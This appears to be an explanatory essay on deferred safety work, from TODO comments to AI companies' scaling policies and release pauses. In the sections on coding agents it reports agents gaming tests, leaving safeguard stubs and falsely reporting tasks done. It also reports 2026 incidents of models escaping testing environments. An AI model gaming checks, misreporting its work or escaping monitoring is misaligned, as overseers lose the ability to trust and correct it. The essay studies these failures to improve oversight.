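For a safeguard, attaching the condition to the risky feature would be better. The team could write a rule that from 2 June the assistant may send email only if an automatic test has found yesterday's test message in the log. If Tomas finishes on time, customers notice nothing. If he doesn't, the assistant switches to drafts, but the rest of the software keeps working and the team can still release fixes. Somebody could edit that rule too, so changes should require approval from someone outside the team.

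### What teams adopted

The most detailed field evidence on managing debt comes from *action research*, in which researchers help an organisation change how it works and study what happens. *Establishing Technical Debt Management* (Wiese, Serwa and colleagues, 2025) describes five workshops developed with a team at one company. Wiese, Serwa and Bittner (2026) then repeated the process with two teams from different companies. Wiese's 2026 guide for practitioners combines the results and calls the approaches that all three teams adopted "best practices".

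One of these practices was to choose a repayment method for each situation instead of applying a single rule. The teams also came to rely on giving each debt a "resubmission date", because, as Wiese observed, debt issues tend to sink to the bottom of the list and go unread once there are too many. When a team meets to discuss upcoming work, it looks again at every debt whose date has passed.

A review date is a weaker closing condition because it requires the team to reconsider the work but not to finish it. Wiese warns against setting the date too soon and recommends at least six months unless the team is waiting for a particular decision. That is sensible for untidy code, but with the log, it would leave customers exposed until September before anyone reconsidered the decision.

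The three teams didn't settle on one way to set priorities, so the guide offers several. One divides the time a repair would take by the time the debt wastes each month, which gives the number of months until the repair has saved as much time as it took. Suppose that without a log, tracing a misdirected email takes two days, and that this happens once a quarter. The debt wastes two-thirds of a day a month, so a three-day repair would take 4.5 months to make up its time. That is a medium priority on the guide's example scale.

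The guide's own conversion table gives a very different answer. It converts "once a quarter" to 0.0027 times a month, or about once in 31 years, when the figure should be about 0.33. At 0.0027, the log takes 46 years to save as much engineering time as it takes up, and it gets the lowest priority. This looks like a slip, and a team can easily correct it. But it affects only rare events, which are what most safeguards exist to deal with. Even the corrected calculation counts only the engineers' time and leaves out the harm to the person whose secret leaked.

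By Wiese's initial estimates, managing debt this way takes 5% to 6% of a team's working time at first and about 3% afterwards. For five engineers who each work 40 hours a week, 3% is six hours a week, so four weeks of running the process would take as long as building the log. The process covers all the team's debts, but a small team with two deferred safeguards might do better to build them than to run the process.

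Wiese's guide doesn't report whether the teams repaid more debt than before, but it recommends charts that would help answer that question, such as the number of debt issues opened and closed each month. It also warns about a misleading chart that adds up the interest on debts that are still open and plots it by the date they were opened. That line always seems to rise because it leaves out debts the team has already repaid.

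Other action research has the same limits. *Technical Debt Guild* (Detofeno et al., 2023) reports on three rounds of changes at one company and lists the difficulty of measuring results among the reasons debt management is hard to introduce. *Deliberative Technical Debt Management* describes two interventions meant to get people in a Danish software department to discuss their debts, a step that may well lead to repayment but is distinct from it.

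Researchers in these projects also helped run the process they were studying. Wiese found that it helped at the start to have someone outside the team do the reminding. A company that adopts the guide alone won't have that person, so its results could be worse than those of the three teams. The studies are good evidence that teams can adopt owners and review dates and will put up with the extra work, but they don't establish that deferred work gets done more often as a result.

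### Deadlines in other industries

Airlines work under a much stricter system. An airliner may fly with broken equipment if the item is on its *minimum equipment list*, which regulators approve in advance. The list often adds a restriction, such as avoiding icy conditions. In the United States, the airline must repair most such items within three, ten or 120 days, depending on the category. After that, the aircraft may not fly until the airline fixes the fault or obtains an extension.

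The aviation system has most of what the assistant's tracker lacks. The deadline comes from a category chosen before the fault occurred, when no flight was waiting. The restriction applies from the first day, and the airline bears the consequence because it loses money while the aircraft is grounded. A software company could also set deadlines in advance. For example, it could decide in January that a missing log for any tool that sends email can be deferred for at most 30 days, no matter who asks for the deferral in March.

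The airline comparison makes deferred software fixes look easier than some of them are. An airline is repairing something that used to work, so it knows what the repair involves. Developers likewise know how to add a missing log. But researchers haven't found a method for making an assistant refuse reliably in Yoruba, and withdrawing the assistant after ten days won't produce one.

Drug regulation is closer to that harder case, because regulators allow companies to postpone work whose result nobody knows. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a drug early on promising evidence and require the company to confirm the benefit afterwards. In 2011, it approved Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth, on those terms. The company completed the required trial, which was reported in 2019 and found no benefit, but the drug stayed on sale until the FDA withdrew its approval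 in 2023.

In late 2022, Congress gave the FDA the power to require a company to have the confirming trial under way before approving the drug. The equivalent for the assistant would be to require Tomas to start building the log before the pilot opens, because a half-built log is much harder to abandon quietly than one that is only an entry in a tracker.

Named owners and public tracking don't ensure that items on a list get closed when no one can enforce them. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, addresses each recommendation to a named official and publishes its status, but it can't compel anyone to act. By December 2022, agencies had not implemented 190 (57%) of the 335 public recommendations on cybersecurity strategy that GAO had made since 2010, SecurityWeek reported.

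That share includes recent recommendations that agencies had had little time to carry out, and it would look better if it covered only those at least five years old. The recommendations also come from an auditor, and an agency may disagree with them, whereas a deferred safeguard is work that the team itself thinks necessary. The figure shows that more than half of a public list can remain undone even with a named official beside every item, but it doesn't show that penalties would have helped.

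Agencies also keep their own lists of known security weaknesses, called plans of action and milestones, with tasks and dates for fixing each one. GAO recommended that the Department of Agriculture require risk assessments to help decide which weaknesses to fix first. Without these assessments, an agency could meet most of its deadlines by fixing whatever is easiest. The assistant team could do the same by closing nine trivial items in May and leaving the log unaddressed.

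### How enforcement fails

A deadline isn't binding if its owner can move it. Airlines can get extensions for some categories of equipment, but they have to tell the regulator. If Tomas's manager alone can move the deadline from 1 June to 1 September, the manager will do so whenever a feature is late, and each extension will look harmless because nothing leaked in the previous three months.

The company should allow extensions, because the lawyers sometimes need another fortnight. But someone who does not gain from the extension should decide whether to grant it, and it should come with a tighter restriction so that the team has a reason to finish early. For example, the company might allow two more weeks if the assistant emails only colleagues at the user's own firm in the meantime.

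Tomas could also meet the deadline by closing the issue without building a useful log. He might log the names of the tools but not the recipients, which someone reading "log tool calls" in a hurry would accept. In the sample that Maipradit, Treude and colleagues read, 58% of removed notes left the problem unfixed. Those developers had no deadline, and a penalty gives people more reason to call something finished.

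Wiese describes a subtler version, in which a team opens a separate issue for the missing tests so that it can close the issue for the feature. The missing tests are still on record, but they are now at the back of the queue, and the manager's chart shows the feature as done.

Outside auditors can also accept a document as proof that a problem is fixed. GAO closed another of its recommendations to the Department of Agriculture because the department had issued a written strategy for managing cybersecurity risk in June 2021. That was fair, since GAO had asked for a strategy. But GAO wrote only that the department *should* now understand its risks better. If a company's closing condition is "write a logging policy", a policy will satisfy it even if staff still can't trace an email.

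A closing condition works better when it describes a test that someone unfamiliar with the work can run. For example, "a colleague can find out within ten minutes where the assistant sent a test message" is harder to fake than "logging complete". It also leaves Tomas free to choose a better design than the one the team had in mind in March.

The stricter the system, the more reason people have not to record deferred safety work. If every recorded gap leads to a deadline and a penalty, an engineer who leaves out a safeguard may not mention it. The company's completion rate could then rise to 100% because only easy items reach the register.

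Software can find only some of these omissions. *Automating TODO-missed Methods Detection and Patching* describes a program that looks for code that should have a TODO comment. Zampetti and others built an earlier program that advises programmers when to document a design shortcut. Maipradit, Treude and colleagues report that about half of its suggestions were right, and that it found about half of the shortcuts it should have. Both programs examine existing code, so they would not detect that nobody has tested refusals in Hindi.

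Asking about debt when work is planned may work better. Wiese recommends that every planned work item, including ordinary features, ask whether it will create debt. Someone who leaves out a known debt then has to answer "no" falsely, which is harder than saying nothing. However, teams often forget to fill in these fields when they are busy with existing debts.

The company can also treat a team better for recording a gap than for keeping quiet about it. A team that records a gap would keep its feature on until the deadline for closing it. If an outside tester finds a gap that the team knew about and didn't record, the company would turn the feature off that day. Tomas would then have a selfish reason to write down the missing log in March, because doing so would give the team three months to close the gap.

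## AI coding agents that write and resolve deferral records

A *coding agent* may write the note instead of Tomas. AI now writes much of the code at the leading AI companies, and a coding agent can take a task in plain words, edit the files, run the tests and submit the result. An agent might build the assistant's email tool in March without a log, leave the comment "TODO: log tool calls" beside it, and be told in September to clear the team's old TODOs.

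In some ways, agents make it easier to turn a note into finished work. Notes take almost no effort to write, and an agent can search all the code for them every night, so nobody has to open the right file to find them. If an agent can also build the log in an hour, nobody has to free up three days of Tomas's time.

The team had waited partly for lack of time, but also because the lawyers hadn't decided who may read customers' email. An agent can't make that decision for them. An agent that saw only the comment wouldn't know the question was open, and might log the full text of every email. That would complete the task but create the privacy problem the team was trying to avoid. As the work takes less time and effort, a larger share of the remaining deferrals will be waiting for a decision or for research, and a bare reminder does little to help resolve those.

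### Notes by agents and about agents

*Characterizing Self-Admitted Technical Debt Generated by AI Coding Agents* (Brahmi, Ouni and colleagues, 2026) analyses 525 comments in which agents admitted technical debt. The comments come from a public dataset of 932,791 pull requests (proposed code changes) by five coding agents, described in *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026). Most of the agents' comments concerned unfinished requirements or design. They were slightly more technically detailed than people's comments, but both often described a problem without explaining how to resolve it.

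Programmers also leave notes about code that an AI tool wrote. Al Mujahid and Imran (2026), in *TODO*, found 6,540 comments mentioning such tools in public Python and JavaScript code, 81 of which also admitted technical debt. In 22 of these, the programmer blamed the generated code for a problem, as in "TODO fix this ChatGPT created code." In 34, the programmer only doubted the code or wanted someone to check it. Another 19 described existing debt that AI had helped with or might help with.

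About 21% of the 81 notes concerned missing tests, compared with 2% in an earlier study of ordinary code. People may well postpone testing more often when AI wrote the code, but the search found only generated code that someone had labelled, and programmers may label code "generated by ChatGPT" because they haven't tested it.

No published study appears to have measured how often anyone completes the work described in agents' notes. Selvanayagam and colleagues report removal rates without separating agents' notes from people's.

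Agents also create technical debt that nobody records. *More Code, Less Reuse* (2026) reports that agents often ignore existing code and write a second version of it, and that reviewers respond to these changes positively or neutrally. If an agent adding a calendar feature writes its own function for sending email, a log attached to the original function won't record those messages, and the team will have no TODO marking the gap.

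A team could ask an agent to look for unrecorded debts, but the agent would need a better signal than heavy repair work after a major change. *When Post-Anchor Metrics Fail* (2026) tested whether such work shows that a team had postponed something. A simple threshold would have flagged 243 of 308 changes. Two people who examined 100 of the 308 found only three real cases of postponed work. They chose the 100 to cover different patterns, so 3% isn't an estimate of how common such cases are. Still, an agent that relied on the threshold would change a lot of code that needed no repair.

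### Who decided to wait?

When Tomas leaves out a log, he knows he did. If an agent leaves it out of a 2,000-line change and Tomas approves the change after a quick look, perhaps nobody decided to leave it out. Yet the TODO reads as though somebody had considered it. When Priya asks in August why the log could wait, Tomas can't tell her, because there was never a reason.

Al Mujahid and Imran saw signs of this in the comments they studied. One programmer kept a function that Copilot had suggested and added, "I have no clue what the regex is doing". (A regex is a pattern for searching text.) The researchers argue that such notes shift the checking to teammates or a future revision, and leave it unclear who is accountable. This is their interpretation, since they didn't follow the code to see whether anyone did the checking.

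In *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 89.8% of 137 programmers surveyed said they always or often verify AI-generated code before using it. In interviews, 14 of 20 participants described testing the code, but only four described examining edge cases. These figures are self-reported, and even someone who does check the code can overlook a missing log, because an email tool, for example, can work perfectly without one.

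The simplest remedy is to make whoever approves an agent's change the owner of every deferral in it. The team could then refuse to merge an agent's TODO until that person adds a reason for the deferral and a condition for closing it.

Much of the writing on lost ownership is opinion. *Faster Code, Deeper Debt?* (Ehsani, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 104 sources on debt in AI-assisted development, of which 73 were blogs, forum posts, industry reports and similar material. The new kinds of debt it lists include "provenance debt" and "governance debt". These labels reflect practitioners' concerns, but not how often the problems occur. The review also found no standard benchmark or specially designed metrics for the debt that language models introduce.

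In *From AI Technical Debt to Agentic Technical Debt*, Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues (2026) took 31 kinds of AI debt from an earlier review and worked out what each might look like in systems of agents. For example, a hidden flaw in one agent might set off failures in others. Researchers can use the list to decide what to look for, but Tukur and colleagues reasoned from earlier literature and didn't measure any of these debts in working systems.

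*Watts and Debts of Agentic Frameworks* (Shany, Sridhar and Vaidhyanathan, 2026) sets out a plan to count admitted debts in five agentic frameworks, the software kits that developers use to build agents. It is a registered report, meaning that the plan was published before the results were collected. The researchers will examine each framework as it stood on 11 April 2026 and again at its next stable release at least three to four months later. No results appear to have come out by early December 2026.

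They mainly ask whether frameworks with more admitted technical debt use more energy, which has little to do with safeguards. Their two snapshots could be more useful here than the energy readings, because someone could check which debt notes disappeared between the snapshots and whether the work those notes described was done.

### Safeguards with nothing inside

A *stub* is a function that doesn't yet do what its name describes. Suppose an agent building an email assistant writes one called "is_recipient_allowed" that returns "yes" for every address. The rest of the assistant's code calls it before sending each email, and a reviewer who sees the name may assume that the assistant checks recipients.

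Nobody seems to have published a figure for how often leading coding agents leave safety-relevant functions in this state. The nearest measure comes from *Decalage* (2026), which tested small language models on C++ code. The models left 27.8% of functions as stubs under a general prompt and 28.5% under a prompt that asked for secure code. Most of these stubs were completely empty. The secure-code prompt changed the models' written reasoning but had no clear effect on how many functions they finished.

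These models are much weaker than the agents companies use, so their rates are a poor guide to the assistant's code. The mismatch between reasoning and code is more worrying, because a reviewer who reads only an agent's explanation could wrongly believe the agent had dealt with security.

Stubs are also hard to count. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) counts a function as incomplete if it contains placeholder wording or an error such as "not implemented". It doesn't count a function that always returns the same value unless such wording is present, because the function's author may have intended it. This rule is fair for ordinary code, but it would miss "is_recipient_allowed" if the agent left no comment. A TODO, despite its faults, would at least make the empty safeguard easy to find.

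### Asking an agent to clear the list

Early attempts to have models resolve recorded technical debt mostly failed. Mastropaolo, Di Penta and Bavota (2023), in *Towards Automatically Addressing Self-Admitted Technical Debt*, collected 5,039 cases from 595 open-source projects in which developers had removed a note admitting such debt. They tested whether models could make the same change. The best model succeeded in 2% to 8% of test cases, depending on how many attempts it got. The researchers counted only exact matches with the developer's code, so they rejected any good solution that differed from it.

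Agents can now do far more. In *SWE-Bench ProMax*, a test of large refactoring jobs (reorganising code without changing what it does), the best model resolved 41.2% of the tasks. The two figures can't be used to measure a rate of progress because the tasks and scoring are too different, and newer agents may do better.

Tests that accept any working solution are fairer than exact matching, but an agent can pass them without doing the job. Hong, Chi and colleagues describe agents that are supposed to move a program to a new design but pass the tests by copying the old implementation. Their benchmark of 20 such migrations therefore also checks whether the migration took place. *Building to the Test* (2026) reports a similar failure, in which agents with access to the tests put the tested behaviour into a throwaway demo and left the library that the user had asked for unused or missing.

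An agent may also act on an outdated note. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* presents 200 tasks in which the reported problem no longer exists and the right response is to leave the code alone. Five recent models still made undesirable changes in 35% to 65% of cases. Telling them to reproduce the problem first only partly helped. For the assistant, that would mean having the agent look for an existing log before it writes a second one.

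CleverThis' *TODO/FIXME Resolution Report* (2026) shows how a real clean-up can satisfy an instruction while leaving all the work undone. An account named HAL9000, which may or may not be an AI agent, replaced the 14 remaining TODO and FIXME keywords in 13 files with plain comments, most of which point to 12 issues in the tracker. Every automated check passed, and the report describes all 14 items as "addressed", although each has the status "deferred".

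Moving the notes to a tracker may have been an improvement, and the report openly corrects an earlier false claim that one item was finished. But the comments about how the software chooses its *sandbox*, the isolated space where it works, refer only to the issue that the same change closed. A count of removed TODOs would show 14, but none were removed because the work was done.

### When the agent reports "done"

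An agent's own report is weak evidence that it has finished. *AgentSWE* (2026) compared agents' final reports on building and improving other agents with records of the agents' actions. The records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion. They contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. A team can therefore give more credit to reports that admit a gap, and should reserve its checks for those that claim success.

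*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) classifies 235 of the misleading claims it examined (69.3%) as overstating success. In 110 of those, the agent had left part of the task unfinished. One agent updated a form and wrote "All changes are in place", but other controls on the same page still worked the old way. An agent could also add logging to only one of the assistant's fourteen tools and report the TODO as done.

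Asking the agent to check again may not help. In one case from *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), a developer asked the agent to recheck a task item by item, and it reported that all 10 items were complete. When the developer then tried the feature, it failed because the database lacked a column.

### A log that can't trace an email

Suppose the team tells an agent in September to clear "TODO: log tool calls". The agent deletes the comment and adds one line after the code that sends email:

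> logger.info("Tool call completed: send_email")

The agent has done what the comment asked. In October, a customer reports a leaked note. Staff can see that the assistant sent 340 emails that day and when it sent them, but not who received them or whose account they came from.

*Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?* (Ouatiti, Sayagh and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to expect trouble here. It compared 4,550 pull requests by agents with 3,276 by people in 81 open-source projects. Agents changed logging less often than people did in 58.4% of the projects where a comparison was possible. They were fairly similar to people in logging errors, but less consistent in logging routine messages such as "operation completed". Software treats a misdirected email as a routine success, so error logging wouldn't record it.

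Instructions didn't reliably help. Agents failed to follow 10 of the 15 logging requests in issues, which is the source of the paper's headline figure of 67%. With so few requests, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 38% to 88%. The researchers also counted a request as met if the agent added, changed or removed logging as asked, so the useless line above would count as a success.

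People made 72.5% of the later repairs to agents' logging code, usually without raising the problem in review. Fixing problems this way works for a log that programmers read every day, but the assistant's email log may go unread until something leaks.

Here is how the agent's line would fare under five checks:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Search the code for remaining TODOs | Pass |
| Build the software and run the old tests | Pass |
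| Test that the email tool calls the logger | Pass |
| Require a sender, recipient, time and result in every entry | Fail |
| Send a test email, then find its recipient in the stored log | Fail |

The agent might well write the third check itself, using a *mock*, a stand-in for the real logger that only records that it was called. According to *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026), 36% of agents' test commits add mocks, compared with 26% of other test commits.

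Requiring certain fields would catch this line, but an agent could satisfy the rule by writing "unknown" as the recipient of every email. The last check is the one to rely on, because it tests what an investigator would want to find out. It should send the message through the real email tool to a new random address each time, so that nobody can hard-code the expected answer. It must also cover every tool that can send email, including any duplicate an agent has added.

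Someone other than the agent should write this test and run it before the work starts, when it should fail. If it passes with no log in place, the test is broken. A crash before the test sends anything is inconclusive. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (2026) records such a result as "unknown", and counts a repair as complete only if the named checks pass on the final version of the code and again after the agent has stopped. The team could apply the same rule before letting anyone, human or agent, delete the TODO.

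## What AI companies have recorded as unfinished, and what followed

Outsiders can't test the safeguards in an AI company's internal systems, so they have to rely on what the company publishes, such as safety frameworks, roadmaps, *system cards* (reports on a new model's abilities and risks) and accounts of things that went wrong. These documents often describe safeguards that the company hasn't built yet, which makes them deferral records. Some companies also keep old versions online, so anyone can trace what became of a promise, much as researchers trace a TODO through a project's commits.

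Deferred work is easier to trace when a company sets a date for it. xAI published a draft of its risk framework in February 2025 and promised a revised version within three months. It missed that deadline in May and published the framework in August. Google DeepMind published its first Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 with the vaguer aim of implementing it fully by early 2025. It published a revised framework that February, but outsiders can't tell whether its staff were following the first one by then.

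### Anthropic's promise to define its next safety level

Anthropic has left an unusually detailed record of the safety decisions it deferred. Its Responsible Scaling Policy was the first framework of its kind published by an AI company, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance. The first version of the policy set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. Anthropic's models were then at ASL-2. The policy described the safeguards for ASL-3 but left ASL-4 for later. Anthropic promised to define ASL-4, including the tests for whether a model had reached it, by the time its models reached ASL-3.

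That promise had a closing condition, which was an event instead of a date. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) helps to show what became of it:

| Version | Date | What happened to the promise |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Anthropic made it |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Anthropic redefined ASLs as groups of safeguards and stopped relying on tests fixed in advance. The changelog entry doesn't mention the promise |
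| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Anthropic dropped the promise, but described some capabilities that would need more than ASL-3 safeguards |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard and left the ASL-4 safeguards for a future update |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Anthropic stopped listing required safeguards for future levels and introduced a roadmap |
| 3.1 to 3.4 | April to July 2026 | Anthropic revised its thresholds and reporting rules but didn't restore the promise |

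Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 safeguards, on 22 May 2025. About seven weeks earlier, it had dropped its promise to define the next safety level, when that work was due or nearly due. It said that dangerous capabilities don't come grouped in neat levels, so defining the next level each time would add needless complexity. It promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

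That is a reasonable argument about how to organise a policy, and Anthropic had done part of the deferred work by describing the more dangerous capabilities. But it replaced its commitment to produce something with one to reconsider, which has the same weakness as a review date in an issue tracker. Readers of the current policy would learn that the original promise had existed only if they also read the changelog.

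Eight days before the release, Anthropic also made the ASL-3 security standard easier to meet. The standard previously excluded only theft by insiders who were both sophisticated and working for a state. After the change, it excluded theft by insiders who were either. Anthropic argued that the danger at this level came mainly from large numbers of people using a model without its safeguards, and that these people were more likely to get around the safeguards than to steal the model. That may well be right, but the timing makes it hard for an outsider to tell whether Anthropic had changed its mind about the danger or about how much it could finish by May.

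Under the policy, Anthropic also deferred safeguards that it later built. In October 2024, it published non-binding plans for its ASL-3 safeguards, including real-time filters on requests and answers, slower monitoring of finished answers, and procedures for responding when someone finds a way around the filters. The policy barred Anthropic from releasing a model with certain dangerous capabilities until its safeguards met the ASL-3 standard. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections running as a precaution, before it had established that the model needed them.

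In this case, release depended on carrying out a written plan, and Anthropic had a commercial reason to release. Anthropic says the policy succeeded in the past in forcing work to happen. That fits the history, though nobody can say how much Anthropic would have built without the policy. Anthropic also wrote the rule, amended it and judged its own compliance.

### From required safeguards to public goals

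Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) instead separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic doesn't promise to follow the industry recommendations if other companies don't.

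Anthropic's reason is that if careful companies paused and careless ones didn't, the careless ones would set the pace. It still promises to delay in some situations, such as when it has a model that can automate AI research, clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, and no strong argument that catastrophic risk is under control. But Anthropic decides whether those conditions hold, and it warns that it will often lack the information to know.

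GovAI thinks that, on balance, it is better for a company to admit such limits than to retain commitments it won't follow. It also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Both points seem right. An engineer who records a due date they don't expect to meet leaves a worse record than one who writes "no date yet", but a team will build very little if everyone writes that.

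The new roadmap lists goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic calls these public goals, "not hard commitments", and says it will grade itself against them. It also says it will try not to lower a goal merely because it couldn't reach it, and that its regular risk reports will discuss any goal it missed. The roadmap is separate from the policy, which summarises the goals but gives no dates for completing them.

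On 2 April 2026, less than six weeks after version 3.0 took effect, Anthropic reported that it had met two goals: launching some ambitious security research projects and writing an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. Both may be useful, but they are only steps towards a safeguard. The short interval suggests that at least some of this work was already under way when Anthropic wrote the goals down, so the roadmap may have had little to do with its completion.

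Another goal involves a log like the one the assistant team was missing. As of July 2026, Anthropic was still planning to collect and keep centralised logs of all critical work on developing its AI, and to have AI search them for security threats and for worrying behaviour by staff or AI systems. It calls this having "eyes on everything". Anthropic had also listed centralised logs among its planned controls in October 2024, but those logs were for security and covered less, so the later goal doesn't show that it failed to build them.

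When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it found four ways it had fallen short, none of which it considered a serious risk. The table shows what Anthropic says it did about them.

| Shortfall | Anthropic's response |
|---|---|
| It finished a round of tests three days after the three-month limit | It extended the limit to six months |
| It replaced a specified test with one it thought better, without updating the policy | It clarified the policy |
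| Some tests didn't use basic methods for drawing out a model's full ability | It began tracking such gaps |
| It couldn't show the safety margin that the policy called for | It changed the policy to note this |

Three of the four responses changed the rule, and the other changed how Anthropic tested its models. Each rule change has a plausible reason. Testing less often may allow better tests, and there is little point in requiring a margin that nobody can measure. But these changes would have reduced a count of unmet requirements by three without adding any safeguard, just as deleting a file reduces the count of TODOs without completing the work.

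Anthropic has kept other promises on time. When it released Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage for every later model that was clearly more capable, and it published one for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Anthropic had committed to producing a document after a specified event, so it was easy to check whether it had kept this promise, whereas promises about how well a safeguard works are harder to check.

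### The flattering ChatGPT update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more *sycophantic*, or inclined to please the user. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week later, explained that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. By its own count, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

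OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems, such as people becoming emotionally dependent on a chatbot. Since February, OpenAI's public rules for model behavior had included an instruction not to be sycophantic. But its pre-release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy and didn't yet incorporate the related research.

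OpenAI's existing checks gave good results, and users in a small trial liked the new version, but some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI relied on the numbers over the testers' impressions, and later admitted that this was the wrong decision. A sycophancy score would have given the testers figures to support their concern.

The missing test is more like a gap between a rule and its enforcement than a deferred safeguard, because OpenAI hasn't described a decision to release first and add the test later. The instruction against sycophancy was in a public document, yet the update passed every release check. The assistant team would be in the same position if its policy required that staff be able to trace every email, but its release checklist covered only speed and crashes.

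OpenAI did create deferral records afterwards. In its first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised better training techniques and more guardrails. The programmer Simon Willison criticised that account as "relatively thin". In its second account, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy to its release tests and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when other metrics looked good. Willison (2025) welcomed this account and compared it to a good engineering report on a service failure.

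OpenAI gave no dates for the changes on its list, but at least part of the work followed quickly. Its system card for GPT-5, published in August 2025, measures sycophancy and reports lower levels than in GPT-4o. Whether a bad score would now stop a launch is harder for outsiders to check, since that depends on what managers decide at the time. The quick follow-up also doesn't show that the written promise caused the work. Millions of people had seen the failure, so OpenAI had every reason to fix it even without publishing a list.

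### Missing monitors in the 2026 incidents

In the summer of 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies escaped from internal testing environments and in some cases hacked into real systems, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Better monitoring might have caught some of these escapes sooner, but that doesn't mean the companies had planned a monitor and put it off.

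To show that a team had deferred a monitor, an investigator needs a record from before the escape that describes the monitor as missing. Without one, it may be that nobody had thought of the danger, or that a working monitor missed the escape. A report written afterwards can make almost any gap look like one that people should have seen.

Anthropic's statements come closest to such a record. Its July policy describes comprehensive logging of its AI development as something it has yet to achieve. In November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had delayed the full internal use of a frontier model (one of its most capable) and limited what staff could do with it while "we continued testing and strengthened our monitoring and controls". These statements show that Anthropic knew its monitoring wasn't yet good enough for that model, but they don't connect a particular missing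 log to a particular escape. The limits on staff use also count in Anthropic's favour because they reduced the exposure while the work continued, as the ban on overlapping routes did for the drones.

### Holding back the release instead

On 30 November 2026, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect attempts to use a model for harm. He said the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Anthropic put off the release instead of the safety work, which is the reverse of the usual deferral.

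The announcement also covered Anthropic's decision to postpone pretraining its next model. Press reports partly conflated this delay with the pause, but *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) separates the two.

| What Anthropic held back | What it was waiting for | Stated time limit |
|---|---|---|
| General release of new frontier models | Better misuse classifiers | None |
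| Pretraining of its next model | Better protection against theft of the model, and better alignment | At least six weeks, and longer if progress by January is unsatisfactory |

The pause on releases has some of the features that make a deferral binding. Its consequence is automatic, because Anthropic can't sell a model it hasn't released. The pause also has a budget. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models.

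The condition for ending the pause is weaker. Amodei didn't give a score that the classifiers must reach, so most outsiders won't be able to tell whether Anthropic ended the pause because the classifiers had improved or because a competitor had released a better model. The outside evaluators who now work inside the company, with access similar to that of employees, may be able to tell. The pause also protects the public only from models that Anthropic hasn't released, so people can still misuse the ones already on sale.

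The pause had been public for less than a week by early December, so its outcome is unknown. The one earlier case comes from Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, who said in October that the company had held back its Mythos model for four months on safety grounds (Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*). Amodei chose this example while defending the company's record, so it is not evidence of what Anthropic usually does.

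People disagree about how much such delays achieve. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the pretraining delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. They are measuring different things, since six weeks could be a real commercial sacrifice and still make little difference to when dangerous models arrive. Neither figure shows whether Anthropic uses the six weeks to finish the security work, which matters most for a deferred safeguard.

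Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it counts against the assumption that investors always react badly when a company waits for a safeguard.

### Scoring promises to the White House

These cases come from companies that happened to publish a lot. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is a more systematic check. In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting *model weights* (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and reporting publicly on what models can and can't do.

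The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. They searched for what each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024 and ignored leaks and press reports. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, about 76%, and the whole group settled the rest. The researchers attributed much of the disagreement to vague wording in the commitments.

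The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple scored lowest with 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper gives the average for that commitment as both 17% and 22.9%. The higher figure must be wrong, because each company had three indicators and none of the five that scored above zero met all three, so together they met at most ten of the 48, or 20.8%.

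The scores measure what companies disclose, which can differ from what they do. A company that guards its weights well scores zero if it doesn't disclose how, though its silence may be sensible, since a detailed description could help a thief. A company can also get full marks for a good description of a safeguard that barely works. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly.

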